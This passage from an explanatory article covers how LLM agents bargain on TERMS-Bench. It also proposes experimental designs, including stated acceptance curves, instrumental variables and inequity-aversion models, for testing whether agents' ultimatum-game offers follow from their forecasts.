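Gemini had the least accurate beliefs of the thirteen models, yet it captured slightly more of the gains than Grok, which had the most accurate. GPT-4o-mini's beliefs were also more accurate than Gemini's, but it captured less than a third as much as Gemini.

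The researchers then repeated negotiations with extra information in the prompt. In one version, they gave the model the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden characteristics, given the negotiation so far, and in another they revealed the characteristics themselves. They compared the results with a reference strategy that is given accurate information about how partners behave in general but has to infer each partner's characteristics.

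With the correct probabilities, Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap between its normal performance and the reference strategy's. With the characteristics revealed, it outperformed the reference strategy. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the correct probabilities, and closed only about 2% of the gap even with the characteristics revealed.

Claude could clearly use information about its partner when that information was definite. The 1% is harder to interpret, because Claude's own estimates may already have been good enough, or it may have struggled to turn probabilities into an offer. A known price limit makes the problem much easier, since the model can aim close to the limit without weighing several possibilities. GPT-4o-mini seems to have had trouble acting on either kind of information.

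An agent may take a smaller share of the gains on purpose. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro made a deal in 99.9% of the negotiations where one was possible and took 52% of the gains on average. An agent trying to share the gains evenly might get similar results, although it couldn't aim for exactly half without knowing the partner's limit. The benchmark counts any gain left to the partner as a loss, so a lower score could reflect either fairness or weak bargaining.

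Models can also respond to a partner without making a best response. All thirteen models did about 1 to 6 percentage points worse when the partner's messages gave honest clues about its stance. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

Researchers could adapt TERMS-Bench for the fairness test. In the last round, the partner can only accept the model's offer or leave both sides with no deal, which makes the offer an ultimatum. The researchers already know the probability that the partner would accept each price, so they would only need to ask the model to forecast those probabilities.

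### Why a correlation is not enough

If a model offers more in the runs where its forecasts are pessimistic, it may be doing so to avoid rejection. But the offer and the forecast could also have a common cause. In some runs, the model may treat the game as an exercise in fairness, which leads it both to offer half and to predict that people will reject lower offers. In that case, making the model more optimistic would not change its offer.

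A weak correlation can also be misleading. Sobotka and colleagues found a correlation below 0.15 between Llama's decoded belief that the opponent would play A and its own probability of playing A. But even a player that always chose the best response to its beliefs could show no correlation across these games, because the payoffs changed from game to game, so the same belief sometimes made A the better choice and sometimes B.

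The way around these problems is to change the agent's expectation at random and see whether its offer changes.

### Telling the agent the acceptance curve

The simplest method is to state the acceptance rates in the prompt. In some runs, a researcher could tell the agent that 10 of 100 earlier responders accepted 10 euros, 30 accepted 20, and so on through Agent A's curve, and that its partner is one of those 100. In the other runs, the prompt would give Agent B's curve. The researcher would assign the curves at random, so a difference in average offers too large to be luck must come from the stated rates.

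A payoff maximiser would offer 40 euros with A's curve and 20 with B's. A risk-neutral agent with a β of 0.25, meaning a moderate dislike of being ahead, would offer 50 and 30. Both agents offer 20 euros less when responders are more willing to accept low offers, which shows that they take the responder's likely behaviour into account. The second agent's higher offers show that it cares about more than its own payoff. An agent that offers half in both cases may be following a rule or have a β above 0.5.

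The researcher should also copy the conversation and ask the agent for its forecasts in the copy. If the forecasts match the rates stated in the prompt but the agent's offer doesn't change with those rates, the agent has understood the information without acting on it. If the forecasts don't match, the agent may not have believed the prompt.

Stating the curve shows how an agent acts on an expectation it was given. Researchers can estimate β from these runs, then use it with the agent's own forecasts to predict its offers in runs where no curve is stated. Accurate predictions would suggest that the agent normally acts on the forecasts it states, provided that its offers vary enough to test this. Researchers could check whether the method recovers the right β by trying it on agents fine-tuned toward known preferences, like those Lu and colleagues trained.

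An agent may also infer from a stated curve what is normal. If it reads that 85% of people accept 20 euros, it may conclude that 20 euros is a decent offer. Its own offer could then fall because its idea of fairness has changed, even if it isn't worried about rejection.

### Using random information as an instrument

Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, found a way to change people's expectations without this problem. They randomly altered the amount that second players sent back and told first players about it. First players who learned of an increase had reason to expect more back, but because the increase was random, they learned nothing from it about how generous people are.

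Economists call such a random influence an instrumental variable. It has to change the belief, and it must affect the choice only through the belief. With two randomly chosen groups that receive different information, the effect of the belief is

difference in average choice / difference in average stated belief

Random assignment gives the groups the same dispositions on average, so a disposition that affects both beliefs and choices can't produce the result. Random errors in the stated beliefs also tend to average out within each group. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a statistically significant effect, which is evidence that people's beliefs influence how much they send.

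In the ultimatum game, a computer could replace the responder's decision with an acceptance half the time. A coin flip would decide which runs used this rule, and only the proposer would know whether it applied. If the responder alone would accept an offer with probability q, the rule raises that probability to 0.5 + 0.5q. Agent A's five probabilities become 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.925 and 0.99, and its payoff-maximising offer falls from 40 to 30. With a β of 0.25, its best offer falls from 50 to 40.

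An offer depends on the whole forecast curve, so the researcher needs to summarise each curve in one number, and the payoff-maximising offer is a natural choice. Suppose the computer rule lowers the average payoff-maximising offer, calculated from the agent's stated forecasts, by 10 euros and lowers the agent's average actual offer by 4 euros. The ratio is 0.4, so a forecast that justifies offering one euro less reduces the actual offer by about 40 cents.

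The ratio measures how strongly an agent's forecasts influence its offers. A payoff maximiser would score 1 and a rule-follower would score 0. The agent with a β of 0.25 would also score 1 in this example, because its offer falls by the same 10 euros, so the ratio doesn't measure how selfish an agent is.

If the information hardly changes the forecasts, the researcher divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes unreliable. The computer rule could also raise offers even though it makes low offers safer, because an agent might think it should be kinder to a responder who has lost some of the power to refuse.

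### Three agents and three acceptance curves

The table shows what three types of agent would offer if they believed each curve. They can offer 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of 100 euros. The payoff maximiser has a Fehr–Schmidt weight β of zero, and the inequity-averse agent has a β of 0.25. Both are risk-neutral and make no mistakes. The other weight, α, doesn't matter because nobody offers more than half. The rule-follower always splits evenly.

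| What the agent believes | Payoff maximiser | Inequity-averse agent | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders accept every offer | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Responders refuse every offer below 40 and accept 40 or 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Responders follow Agent A's curve | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The first two rows separate the rule-follower from the other two agents. The first row, certain acceptance, is the stronger test because an even split there costs the payoff maximiser 40 euros, compared with 10 in the second row. Only Agent A's curve separates the payoff maximiser from the inequity-averse agent. No row separates all three, so a researcher needs Agent A's curve and at least one of the first two rows.

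Under A's curve, the difference between the two agents' best offers is easy to miss if agents make mistakes, because the payoff maximiser loses only 2 euros on average by offering 50, and the inequity-averse agent loses only 2.25 units of utility by offering 40. A researcher who supplies the curve can choose one under which agents lose more by making these mistakes. Suppose, for example, that 63% of responders accept any offer from 10 to 40, and all of them accept 50. The payoff maximiser would then offer 10, which earns it 6.70 euros more on average than offering 50. The inequity-averse agent would offer 50, which it values 5.90 units more than offering 10.

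Other agents can produce the same patterns. An agent with a β of 0.6 would offer half in every row, like the rule-follower, and a selfish agent with the square-root utility function would make the same three offers as the inequity-averse agent. Chips of unequal value would again help tell the first pair apart, and gambles without a partner would help with the second.

Some inequity-averse agents would be easier to recognise. If an agent dislikes large gaps much more than small ones, it might offer 20 or 30 euros even when responders accept every offer. A selfish agent would have no reason to do this, however risk-averse it was.
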